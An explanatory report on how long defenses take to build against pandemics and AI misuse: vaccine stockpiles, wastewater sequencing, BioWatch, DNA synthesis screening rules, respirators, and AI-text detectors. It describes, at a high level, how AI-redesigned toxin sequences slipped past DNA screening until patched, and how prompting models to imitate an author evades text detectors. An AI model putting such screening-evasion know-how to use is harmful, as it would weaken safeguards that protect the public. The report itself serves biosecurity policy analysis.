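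Stockpiles also expire. The United States had bought millions of doses of a newer, safer smallpox vaccine that also works against mpox, a related disease, but most had expired by the time mpox spread in 2022. Only about 2,400 usable doses were in the country. More were in Denmark, some still in bulk. Gavi, an international body that buys vaccines for poorer countries, planned to set up a global mpox stockpile in 2026.

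A stockpile of vaccines may be useless against an unknown pathogen, because each vaccine trains the immune system to recognize a specific target. For example, Ervebo targets the surface protein of Zaire ebolavirus, and nobody yet knows whether it protects people against Bundibugyo, a close relative. An attacker who knows which vaccines a government has stored can also choose or alter a pathogen to evade them.

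Vaccines that protect against a whole group of viruses might help, because countries can stockpile them before an outbreak. *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* models one against sarbecoviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19. In its scenarios, countries hold enough for 40%, 60% or 80% of their eligible people and start using it once reported deaths worldwide pass a threshold, while developers prepare a vaccine for the exact virus. Even if the stockpiled vaccine worked less well than the specific one, it could save many lives because people would receive it months earlier. It would have to target the right group of viruses, whereas respirators, which filter the air people breathe, don't depend on identifying the pathogen. Earlier detection would give any of these defenses more time.

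## How long does disease surveillance take to build?

The United States took about three years to extend wastewater testing to 45% of its population. Networks that can find an unknown virus have so far reached only a few percent. Even once a system exists, an outbreak can take weeks or months to grow large enough to detect. In the exposure model, this wait adds to the preparation period, because vaccine design starts only after the virus is found.

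### Four ways to notice an outbreak

- **Clinical reporting:** doctors see unusual patients, laboratories identify the cause, and somebody tells the health authorities. This needs little new equipment, but people have to fall ill, seek care and get the right test.
- **Air sampling:** pumps draw air through filters, and laboratories check the filters for a short list of pathogens. It can give a warning before anyone has symptoms, if the attacker releases the pathogen near a sampler.
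- **Targeted wastewater testing:** infected people shed viruses into the sewers, and laboratories look for them with PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. One sample can represent a whole city, but the test finds only what it was designed to find.
- **Metagenomic sequencing:** a machine reads all the genetic material in a sample as short fragments, called reads, and software compares them with known genomes. This can reveal an unknown pathogen. It is expensive because nearly all the reads from sewage come from harmless organisms.

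Clinical reporting failed to detect the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak for months. WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) records an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. A laboratory identified the virus on 15 May. Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026) reports that genetic evidence later showed the outbreak had begun about three months before the virus was identified, which means it had spread for roughly 80 days before the alert.

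Part of the delay came from the first tests, which could detect only the Zaire type of Ebola, according to the Wikipedia article *2026 Ituri Province Ebola epidemic*. Health experts had also warned that cuts to foreign aid and surveillance could weaken detection in fragile regions (Insurance Journal, 2026). Wastewater testing would probably have helped little, since few people in that part of the country have sewers.

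### BioWatch

President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in January 2003, about 15 months after the anthrax letters. The government installed the first air samplers within months, partly by using existing air-pollution stations. It later extended the system to more than 30 metropolitan areas, for about $80 million a year. Technicians collect the filters by hand, usually once a day, so a result arrives 12 to 36 hours after a release.

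BioWatch took months to set up, but two decades of work did not produce a better system. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has twice tried to replace the equipment. The first replacement, Generation 3, would have collected and analyzed samples automatically. DHS canceled it in 2014 but remained committed to the existing system, according to Defense Daily's *Despite Canceling Next-Generation Bio-Detection System, DHS Examining Upgrades, Advances To BioWatch*. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports that the department later paused the second, Biodefense in the 21st Century, until it had assessed what the technology could do.

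By May 2026, the DHS office that ran BioWatch no longer existed. Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) reports that Congress had directed the change and DHS had spread the office's staff and money among its other parts. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications, the president's 2027 budget proposal would still fund BioWatch through a separate office inside the cybersecurity agency CISA.

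### The US wastewater system

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched the National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020 to track the virus that causes COVID-19. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system grew.

| | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
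| Sites | 295 | 1,967 | 1,871 |
| Share of the population | About 12% | About 45% | About 45% |

Coverage then stopped growing. Most sites serve cities, and about one in five American homes has no connection to a public sewer. However, a surveillance system can protect people without sampling most of them, because a warning from one city is useful in others.

The median time from collecting a sample to reporting the result also fell, from 14 days in 2022 to 7 in 2023. Laboratories took only two or three of those days to test the sample. Submitting the data, which many health departments still did by hand, took most of the rest.

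Adding a new target to the network was much faster than building the network. The number of sites testing for H5 bird flu rose from 25 in 2023 to 551 after the virus spread among dairy cattle in 2024. This approach works only for pathogens that have already been identified, because a laboratory needs part of a pathogen's genetic sequence to design the test.

The CDC gave state health agencies more than $500 million in temporary emergency funding to build the National Wastewater Surveillance System, according to the American Society for Microbiology. Running it costs about $125 million a year, or less than a dollar for each person covered. Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) reported that an appropriations act signed in February 2026 seemed to have averted a funding crisis. But the CDC expected to run out of money for the national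 program after 30 September, and the government proposed cutting the annual budget to $25 million, according to the Maxwell School's *Larsen Speaks to Newsweek About Funding Cuts* (2026).

By June 2026, the system had about 1,300 sites, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026). Several states planned to continue testing whatever Congress decided. More than 100 sites that Verily tested under a CDC contract were at the most immediate risk.

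### Networks that can find unknown pathogens

CASPER, the largest American network for sequencing wastewater, is a coalition that includes SecureBio, a nonprofit biosecurity organization. Justen, Rushford and colleagues (2026), in *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*, report that CASPER sampled 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025. Those sites serve 13 million people, about 4% of the country. Each sample produced about a billion pairs of reads. Two of the network's laboratories doubled their output in the second quarter of 2025, according to *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025), published by SecureBio's detection team, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory. The team relied mainly on funding from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy.

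In March 2026, SecureBio Detection (2026) reported that the network's fastest result so far was telling a local health department about measles seven days after the sample was collected. The team thinks it can reach five days, and eventually three with much more money. It also collects nasal swabs from volunteers in Boston and had gathered more than 16,000, three quarters of them in the latest winter season.

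Britain has put more of its sequencing in hospitals. In 2023, the UK government committed to work out what a national surveillance network should look like. In June 2024, the UK Health Security Agency approved a £38 million program for sequencing pathogens. It later spread the same money over three years instead of two because of other priorities.

The UK government's July progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), reports that 18 hospital sites were setting up metagenomic tests for severe respiratory illness, with a target of 30 within a year. The tests gave a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. Eight large hospitals were sending data to mSCAPE, a national platform for detecting trends. Hospital sequencing can identify an unexpected virus from very few patients, but only after someone is ill enough to be admitted.

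Britain also had 31 wastewater sites, which tested for 12 chosen pathogens. England monitored the sewage of most of its population during the pandemic but ended that program in 2022. UKHSA (2025) announced the new wastewater project only in August 2025, so the agency had to rebuild part of what it had closed.

### How many people are infected before the alarm?

For wastewater sequencing, the answer depends on how many people are infected, how much virus they shed and how many reads the laboratory pays for. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, combines sequencing data from four earlier studies with estimates of how common 11 viruses were at the time. It uses these to calculate RA(1%), the share of all reads that would come from a virus if 1% of the population caught it in a week.

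For small outbreaks, the share rises in proportion to new infections. If a laboratory sequences n reads each week and raises the alarm after k reads from the virus in total, the share of people infected by then is approximately

C = 1% × k / (n × RA(1%)).

The number of infections before an alarm therefore halves if the number of reads doubles or if people shed twice as much virus. RA(1%) also reflects everything that happens before sequencing, such as rainwater diluting the sewage, the virus decaying in the pipes and the laboratory's method of concentrating the virus.

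For the COVID-19 virus, RA(1%) was about 600 times higher in one study than in another. The table shows what it would take to detect a similar virus at one site, with an alarm after 100 reads. Some samples first went through a "panel", a set of molecular probes that capture about 40 known respiratory viruses.

| Samples | Weekly reads to detect it at 1% infected | Yearly cost at 1% | Yearly cost at 0.01% |
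|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Northern California | 430 million | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Ohio | 260 billion | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |
| Southern California, with panel | 24 million | $101,000 | $287,000 |
| Northern California, with panel | 600 | $69,100 | $69,100 |

If CASPER collected its billion read pairs every week, and each pair counted as one read, it would detect such a virus once 0.43% of people had caught it under Northern California's conditions, or 1.7% under Southern California's. In a city of a million, that is 4,300 or 17,000 people. Under Ohio's conditions it would never detect the virus, because the formula requires more than 100% of people to have caught it. Norovirus, which spreads through feces, is far easier to find. Under Southern California's conditions, the same sequencing would detect it after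 about nine infections in a million people.

The panel makes detection much cheaper, but it may miss the unfamiliar or engineered viruses that metagenomic sequencing is meant to find. Even without a panel, 100 reads trigger an alarm only if the software flags them as suspicious.

CASPER once found a single measles case in an area with more than a million people, which is far better than expected from these estimates. Measles is easy to recognize, so an analyst may need only a few reads. SecureBio adds that nobody has counted the measles cases the network missed, so this detection is weak evidence of its usual sensitivity.

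### What is an earlier alarm worth?

While an outbreak grows exponentially, detecting it at C₂ infections instead of C₁ gives T × log₂(C₁/C₂) days of extra warning, where T is the doubling time in days. Detecting it at a tenth of the infections therefore gains about 3.3 doubling times. That is about 17 days if infections double every five days, but only about 8 if they double every two and a half.

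Going from 1% to 0.01% gains 33 days at the slower rate. By the table's figures, this would cost an extra $7.6 million per site per year in Southern California without the panel and $186,000 with it.

Faster reporting can be a cheaper way to gain time. If infections double every five days, they grow 2.6-fold in a week. The American system therefore gained as much by cutting its reporting time from 14 days to 7 as it would have by making its tests 2.6 times as sensitive. Cutting CASPER's best time from seven days to three would help as much as doing about 1.7 times as much sequencing.

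The gain also depends on when doctors would have noticed the outbreak. Suppose a new virus puts 2% of infected people in hospital about ten days after infection, and doctors recognize something unusual after 20 patients. (Wuhan's authorities announced the new pneumonia in December 2019 with 27 known patients.) By then, the 1,000 infections of ten days earlier would have grown to about 4,000. In a city of a million, that is 0.4%, almost the same as CASPER's estimated threshold under Northern California's conditions. But the sequencing result would arrive a week later, when 1.1% had been infected, so doctors would notice the outbreak first.

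Sequencing has a much bigger advantage when a pathogen spreads for a long time before causing recognizable illness. HIV had been circulating for decades when American doctors described the first AIDS patients in 1981. An attacker might choose a pathogen with a long incubation period so that it spreads widely before doctors notice it.

A gain of 17 days is small compared with the eleven months the first COVID-19 vaccines took, though it can still prevent many cases if an epidemic is about to peak. It helps more with measures that are ready immediately, such as contact tracing. Tracers who start 17 days earlier have a tenth as many infected people to find and may still be able to stop the outbreak completely.

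### From alarm to action

All of these gains depend on someone acting when surveillance detects a threat. If officials take 17 days to decide, the delay cancels the entire gain from a tenfold improvement in sensitivity.

Officials often have good reason to hesitate before acting on a positive result. In its first decade or so, BioWatch produced about 150 positive results, none of them from an attack. Many came from harmless relatives of the target bacteria that live naturally in soil and air. Closing an airport or giving a city antibiotics each time would have done more harm than good.

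Large networks also produce many errors because they run so many tests. Suppose 1,300 wastewater sites each test two samples a week for one virus, and one test in a thousand is wrongly positive. The network would raise about 135 false alarms a year. If officials waited for a second positive sample from the same site, random errors would cause only about one false alarm every seven years. The wait of three or four days would let infections grow by about 60%, but that is a modest drawback for a much more reliable alarm.

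A repeat sample doesn't help when the genetic material is real but harmless. SecureBio found mumps in sewage downstream from an international airport. The virus exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so it probably came from a recently vaccinated traveler. A PCR test might have shown only that mumps was present. Suspicious reads had also begun to overwhelm SecureBio's human reviewers, so the team gave the clear-cut cases to AI models, which cut the reviewers' work by about 80%.

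London's polio response in 2022 shows how long confirmation and action can take in a rich country with an established system. Laboratories there normally find one to three polioviruses a year in sewage, usually from people vaccinated abroad. But samples from February to May 2022 contained related viruses, so the virus was probably spreading from person to person. The UK Health Security Agency declared a national incident on 22 June, and the government announced booster doses for children aged one to nine on 10 August, 49 days later. The wait did little harm, because most Londoners were already immune, and no one in Britain is known to have been paralyzed. If a virus's infections doubled every five days, they would grow almost 900-fold in 49 days.

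Signals can also go unconfirmed. In March and April 2026, a program that scans public reports picked up four clusters of illness resembling viral hemorrhagic fever in the region where the Bundibugyo outbreak emerged, the first on 9 March. It is unclear how many of them the Bundibugyo virus caused, but a team with the right test could have found out weeks before the alert of 5 May.

WHO declared an emergency on 16 May, the day after the laboratory identified the virus. Uganda confirmed its first two imported cases at about the same time, near the start of its own outbreak. When its outbreak officially ended on 27 August, Uganda had recorded 20 cases, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo had more than 5,500, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). Early detection explains only part of the difference, because Uganda had stopped several Ebola outbreaks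 before and wasn't fighting this one in a conflict zone.

Experience and contacts may matter as much as equipment. In an opinion piece in The Hill, a former official argues that BioWatch helped Seattle detect COVID-19 early even though its sensors weren't looking for the virus. The program's local committees were the only place where the city's health and public safety leaders met regularly, so they already knew whom to call.

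## How long do DNA synthesis screening and protective equipment take?

The DNA industry adopted voluntary screening rules in 2009, seven years after researchers announced that they had built a working virus from synthetic DNA. The first US screening policy with independent tests and penalties takes full effect in October 2027. Respirators and air-cleaning equipment can protect people against any airborne pathogen from the first day of an outbreak, but only if somebody has made or installed them beforehand.

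### How suppliers check orders

Most biologists order DNA by sending a sequence to a supplier, which builds the molecule and ships it. Some laboratories make their own with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer.

A DNA supplier's software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a "sequence of concern", the supplier looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Gammack, who runs one of these companies, describes the process in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

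Much of the work of screening goes into false alarms, which staff have to review by hand, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. Dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives, and vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses. Suppose one order in a million comes from an attacker and the software flags one order in a hundred. Staff then review 10,000 flagged orders for every malicious one. The sequence alone can't settle most of these cases, so checking the customer matters as much as the software.

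Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. A supplier that skips it may win the order instead, so Gammack and others in the industry have asked for binding rules.

### Twenty-five years of rules

| Date | Step | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Researchers announce a poliovirus built from synthetic DNA | |
| 2009 | Large suppliers adopt a common screening protocol | No |
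| 2010 | First US government guidance | No |
| 2017 | The suppliers update their protocol | No |
| 2023 | The US government revises its guidance | No |
| April 2024 | White House framework | For federally funded buyers, planned from April 2025 |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders a replacement | Leaves the 2024 duties in doubt |
| November 2026 | New national policy | For federally funded buyers, in stages until October 2027 |

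The suppliers behind the 2009 protocol formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members promise to check both orders and customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes the 2010 guidance as the first comprehensive federal advice on screening. For the next 13 years, the government encouraged screening but did not require it. An executive order then made following the 2023 guidance a condition of research funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

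The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) required recipients of federal life sciences research funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from companies that followed the framework. Suppliers could choose their own screening software and certified their own compliance. The requirement for buyers was due to start on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, a new executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

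The replacement for the old framework came 15 months after its deadline. In the meantime, part of the old timetable remained in effect. On 13 October 2026, suppliers were supposed to start detecting sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before that date, the government still had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this, as Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*.

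#### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the new national policy on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what a supplier must do to sell to federally funded researchers:

- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that NIST has verified;
- verify who its customers are;
- report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years.

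NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and will test suppliers with realistic trial orders. Benchtop machines may run a job only if verified software has approved it, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to start. A later president can also change the policy without Congress.

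Biosecurity experts cautiously welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much in 340 days. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes suppliers will extend the checks to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back older machines but doesn't require it.

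Two bills would cover the rest of the American market. The Senate bill, from January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by all gene synthesis providers (National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026)). The House bill went to committee on 31 August (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)). NTI wants Congress to merge them, pass the result early in 2027 and give the department a year to write the rules. Even on that schedule, binding rules for every American supplier would arrive in about 2028.

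#### Britain, the European Union and Australia

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025 as part of its draft Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. In May 2026, EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026) still described Britain and the EU, along with New Zealand and the United States, as "taking steps toward" requirements.

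The same release carried a letter from more than 120 people proposing a quicker route for Australia. Imported synthetic DNA already needs a permit there, so the government could make supplier screening a condition of the permit without passing a new law. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to the US market, even without a treaty.

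#### How many orders do suppliers screen?

The most widely quoted figure for screening coverage is the IGSC's 2017 estimate that its members had 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* concludes that a fifth of production goes unscreened, but some companies outside the consortium may screen too. The IGSC's estimate is also nine years old, comes from the industry, and describes capacity rather than orders. It doesn't measure how often members catch dangerous orders.

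Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a different goal for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests. Counting companies is stricter than counting production capacity, because a few large firms make most of the DNA and dozens of small ones make the rest. It also reflects the actual risk better, since an attacker needs only one careless supplier.

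They also want published information to leave attackers unsure which suppliers have weak screening. That is sensible, but it means outsiders may never see figures on screening coverage as good as those for software patches.

### The Paraphrase Project

Screening software looks for resemblance to known threats. In the autumn of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to wonder whether AI tools for designing proteins could get past it, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. These tools can propose a protein that has a different sequence from a known threat but may still do the same job.

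Horvitz, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the protein designer David Baker tried this on one toxin while preparing for a workshop that October. They sent the redesigned sequences to four DNA synthesis companies, and nearly all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025). At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute their paper.

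They kept it confidential and worked with the makers of screening software, much as a researcher reports a software flaw under embargo. The larger study tested screening systems from four developers on computer-generated variants of many harmful proteins. The team used an AI tool called OpenFold to predict how each variant would fold, which helped them judge which ones might still work. The systems missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Microsoft's summary of *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) puts the number in the thousands.

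Updating the screening software took about ten months. Particle News' *Microsoft-led study exposes AI biosecurity gap as patches lift detection* reports that the updated systems caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work, and that three of the four developers deployed the updates. The study appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the first test.

The improvement is hard to express as a single number because the near-total failure in 2023 concerned one toxin, while the 97% covers many proteins and only the variants that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made any of the proteins, so some of the 3% that still passed screening may be harmless, and some variants that the researchers discounted may be harmful.

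Ten months is short compared with the time other biological defenses take. The update had to reach only a few software developers, who could pass it on to the suppliers they served, and the public didn't have to install anything. But the update didn't affect suppliers that don't screen, and it covered only redesigned versions of proteins already known to be dangerous. One scientist who commented for the Science Media Centre thought the harder problem was predicting which entirely new proteins might be harmful.

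#### Who can see the data

A software embargo normally ends with full publication, but here the most sensitive material remains restricted. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the researchers sorted their data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the software itself. Anyone who wants more than the public part applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access.

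Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and believes *Science* is the first leading journal to formally accept such an arrangement. The scheme lets other scientists check the results without making the candidate toxins public. Its value depends on the committee's judgment and on IBBIS keeping the files secure for decades.

### Respirators and clean air

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face, so air comes in through the filter rather than around the edges. The filter in an N95, the standard American disposable type, stops at least 95% of very small test particles. Reusable respirators have a rubber facepiece and replaceable filters, and usually seal better than disposable ones.

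Indoor air cleaning removes or inactivates airborne microbes before people breathe them in. Fans can bring in outside air, filters can trap particles, and ultraviolet light can inactivate microbes. Like respirators, these methods protect only against infections that spread through the air.

The Wells–Riley equation, a standard model of airborne infection, shows how air cleaning and masks work together. A person's risk of infection is P = 1 − e^(−D), where D is the dose of infectious particles the person inhales. The dose is inversely proportional to the rate at which the air is cleaned and directly proportional to the share of particles that get past the mask. Suppose a worker who shares a room with an infectious colleague has a 20% chance of infection per shift when the ventilation replaces the air twice an hour.

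| Protection | Risk in one shift | Risk over 100 such shifts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | Almost 100% |
| Air cleaned at six times the rate | 3.7% | 98% |
| Respirator that lets in 10% of particles | 2.2% | 89% |
| Both | 0.4% | 31% |
| Both, with a respirator that lets in 1% | 0.04% | 4% |

A nurse or power plant operator might have to work through a long epidemic, so the last column matters more than the one before it. Most of the remaining gain comes from a better respirator, and a good seal often matters more than a better filter. Real workers would not meet an infectious colleague on every shift, especially if other measures kept infections rare.

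Protecting individual workers is easier than stopping an epidemic. If each infected person would otherwise infect five others, an epidemic shrinks only when people prevent more than 80% of infections. A respirator that blocks 90% of the dose prevents roughly 90% of infections when the dose is low, but people take respirators off to eat, sleep and talk to their families. If they wear them for 70% of their risky contacts, they prevent only 63% of infections, and each infected person still infects almost two others.

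#### Stockpiles and installation

Production and distribution are the slow stages of defensive lead time for respirators. Many hospital workers had to reuse disposable masks in early 2020, when demand surged worldwide. A stockpile of respirators avoids that rush and, unlike a vaccine reserve, protects against many diseases.

The size of a stockpile depends heavily on the type of respirator. Two million essential workers who each use one disposable mask per shift need 200 million masks for 100 shifts. With reusable respirators, they need two million, plus spare filters. A reusable stockpile therefore takes less space and leaves workers less dependent on factories during an emergency. But straps and seals deteriorate, so somebody has to pay for replacements even in years without a pandemic. Workers also need to test which size fits them, preferably in advance.

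Air cleaning is slow to install across a country's buildings, but once it is running, it protects everyone in the room, even if nobody has noticed the outbreak or remembered to put on a mask. If owners equipped 5% of the country's buildings each year, half would have it after 10 years. Portable plug-in filters can protect people in some of the remaining buildings, as long as factories can make enough of them.

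### Delay, Detect, Defend

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) combined these measures into one plan. In it, Esvelt forecast that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to cause a new pandemic single-handedly. He had told Congress that, as far as anyone knew, nobody yet had a credible weapon of this kind (Esvelt, 2021).

The first part, delay, means keeping the number of people with that ability small for as long as possible. Screening does this by making the physical material harder to get. Esvelt would also discourage research that identifies which viruses could cause a pandemic, since such a finding can't be withdrawn. Controls on AI tools are another option, but they are less dependable than screening DNA orders, because only 3% of the 375 biological AI tools in a survey cited in the Australian letter had any safeguards.

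The second part is surveillance that can find an unfamiliar pathogen, such as wastewater sequencing. A follow-up, *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), calls a pandemic "stealth" if it spreads widely before it makes many people ill, and "wildfire" if everyone notices it but it is so contagious and deadly that essential workers stay at home.

The third part, defense, starts with protective equipment because of the wildfire case. Jeremy's forum summary in *Delay, Detect, Defend* gives the goal as eliminating the virus while maintaining food, water, power, policing and health care. If the people who run these services trust their equipment enough to come to work, everyone else can stay home until infections fall.

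Esvelt doesn't expect vaccines to arrive in time for a deliberately caused pandemic. He told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that the omicron variant infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States in the 100 days after scientists first sequenced it. A virus that attackers released in several places at once could spread faster, so a vaccine program that met the 100-day target would still come too late for most people.

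#### Is the threat realistic?

The forecast of tens of thousands of capable people is an extrapolation, and critics can point to how hard laboratory work remains. In the 2025 trial with novices, access to language models brought no clear benefit. SecureBio and RAND later examined the models' answers to participants and found that the advice was often wrong, according to Homeland Security Newswire. This explains part of the result but also makes it less reassuring, because developers can correct bad advice in newer models more easily than a chatbot can teach manual skill. Esvelt's forecast also concerns trained people, whom the trial did not study.

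Cleaner air and a stock of respirators may be worth buying even if Esvelt is wrong about attackers, because both would help in a natural pandemic and cleaner air would also reduce ordinary influenza every winter. The case for screening depends more on the threat, since screening has much less value if nobody wants to misuse DNA, though it is also cheaper.

#### Would the plan work?

Discouraging research on dangerous viruses has a drawback for defenders. Vaccine developers knew what to target in 2020 because of earlier work on SARS and MERS, and less knowledge might mean slower vaccines next time. Esvelt objects to a narrower kind of work, predicting which animal viruses would spread among people. He told Congress that success at this would increase proliferation at least a hundredfold. The disagreement is about whether such predictions help vaccine developers more than they help attackers,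 and vaccine developers need much longer to act on them.

Gronvall objects to the emphasis on synthesis. She considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, because biologists can alter organisms without ordering new DNA. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. Esvelt accepts that the new American rules have gaps but defends them because they make misuse harder.

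The two positions on vaccines are also less opposed than they look. New Zealand kept infections low for well over a year without good respirators for most of its workers, while other countries tested and produced a vaccine. Better equipment could let more countries do the same, including those that can't close their borders. Vaccine developers would then have more than 100 days, because they would only need to deliver a vaccine before people grew tired of the restrictions.

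## How long did defenses against AI-made text, voices and images take?

The United States passed a federal law against intimate deepfakes, realistic fake sexual images of real people, about seven and a half years after they began to spread online. Platforms had another year to comply. Detectors for AI-written text arrived within months of the model that prompted them, but they worked poorly on text from later models.

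### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts. So it published only the smallest version at first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI hoped the nine months would let researchers work on the risks and give the public time to become warier of what it read.

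Researchers did build defenses in that time:

- In May, OpenAI published samples of GPT-2's writing and a simple detector. It correctly classified 74% of texts when tested on the full model, where guessing would have scored 50%.
- The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built GROVER, a model that wrote fake news and could also recognize text from its own family of models with 92% accuracy.
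- GLTR, a tool that highlights how predictable each word is, raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%.
- By November, OpenAI had a better detector, based on a language model called RoBERTa, with about 95% accuracy on text from the full GPT-2.

OpenAI considered 95% accuracy too low for a detector used alone, and had estimated in August that a deployed system would need 99.9–99.99%. If AI wrote 10,000 of a million posts, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of text would catch 9,500 of the AI posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag 990.

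#### How the detectors aged

*RAID* (2024), a benchmark for text detectors, tested the larger version of OpenAI's RoBERTa detector on text from newer models, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts.

| Model that wrote the text | Year of release | Share of its texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 96.3% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 72.4% |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | 53.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 33.8% |

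GROVER also could not reliably recognize text from other models, according to research cited in *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022). Expert human readers had identified GPT-2's text about 70% of the time, but people did no better than chance with GPT-3, according to *Transformer and Hybrid Deep Learning Based Models for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2024).

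OpenAI released another detector in January 2023, this time for text from many models. *AI Correction* (2023) reports that it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it in July because of its low accuracy, according to a note added to the company's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

Commercial detectors have since become much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the best of them, Pangram, made almost no errors on medium-length and long passages. An open-source detector based on RoBERTa wrongly flagged roughly 30–78% of human texts as AI-written. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested Pangram and two rivals on text from three frontier models. When the models wrote from a simple prompt, each detector missed at most 2 of 297 passages. When the researchers gave the models five samples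 of an author's work to imitate, the detectors missed 10–18% of passages overall and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

Good detection of ordinary AI text took about six years from GPT-2's announcement, and people still have an easy way to improve their chances of avoiding it. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) consider commercial detectors poorly suited to academic and other high-stakes uses, but institutions still use them. NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI conference, ran the detector Pangram on 969 position paper submissions, and 273 got the highest possible score for AI use.

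#### Was the delay unnecessary?

Critics of GPT-2's staged release, including many academics, called the risk overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt (Fortune, 2025). Later evidence partly supports them. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during the staged release. By August 2019 it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers published larger models before November. The last part of the delay therefore kept little from people with technical skill.

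However, OpenAI had mostly watched public forums and could not see what governments or organized criminals were doing. GPT-2 was also hard to use for fraud, because somebody had to pick out the convincing texts. Delaying a capability that does little harm per day prevents little harm, even if defenders use the time well.

Jack Clark, who worked on the release, later compared the decision to a market bet, where an investor can be right about the direction but wrong about the timing. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) adds that by 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for around $20. The 2019 detectors were already failing by the time much more capable text generators became popular. The procedures for sharing an unreleased model with outside researchers lasted longer, and were an early form of the restricted release that Anthropic later used for Mythos Preview.

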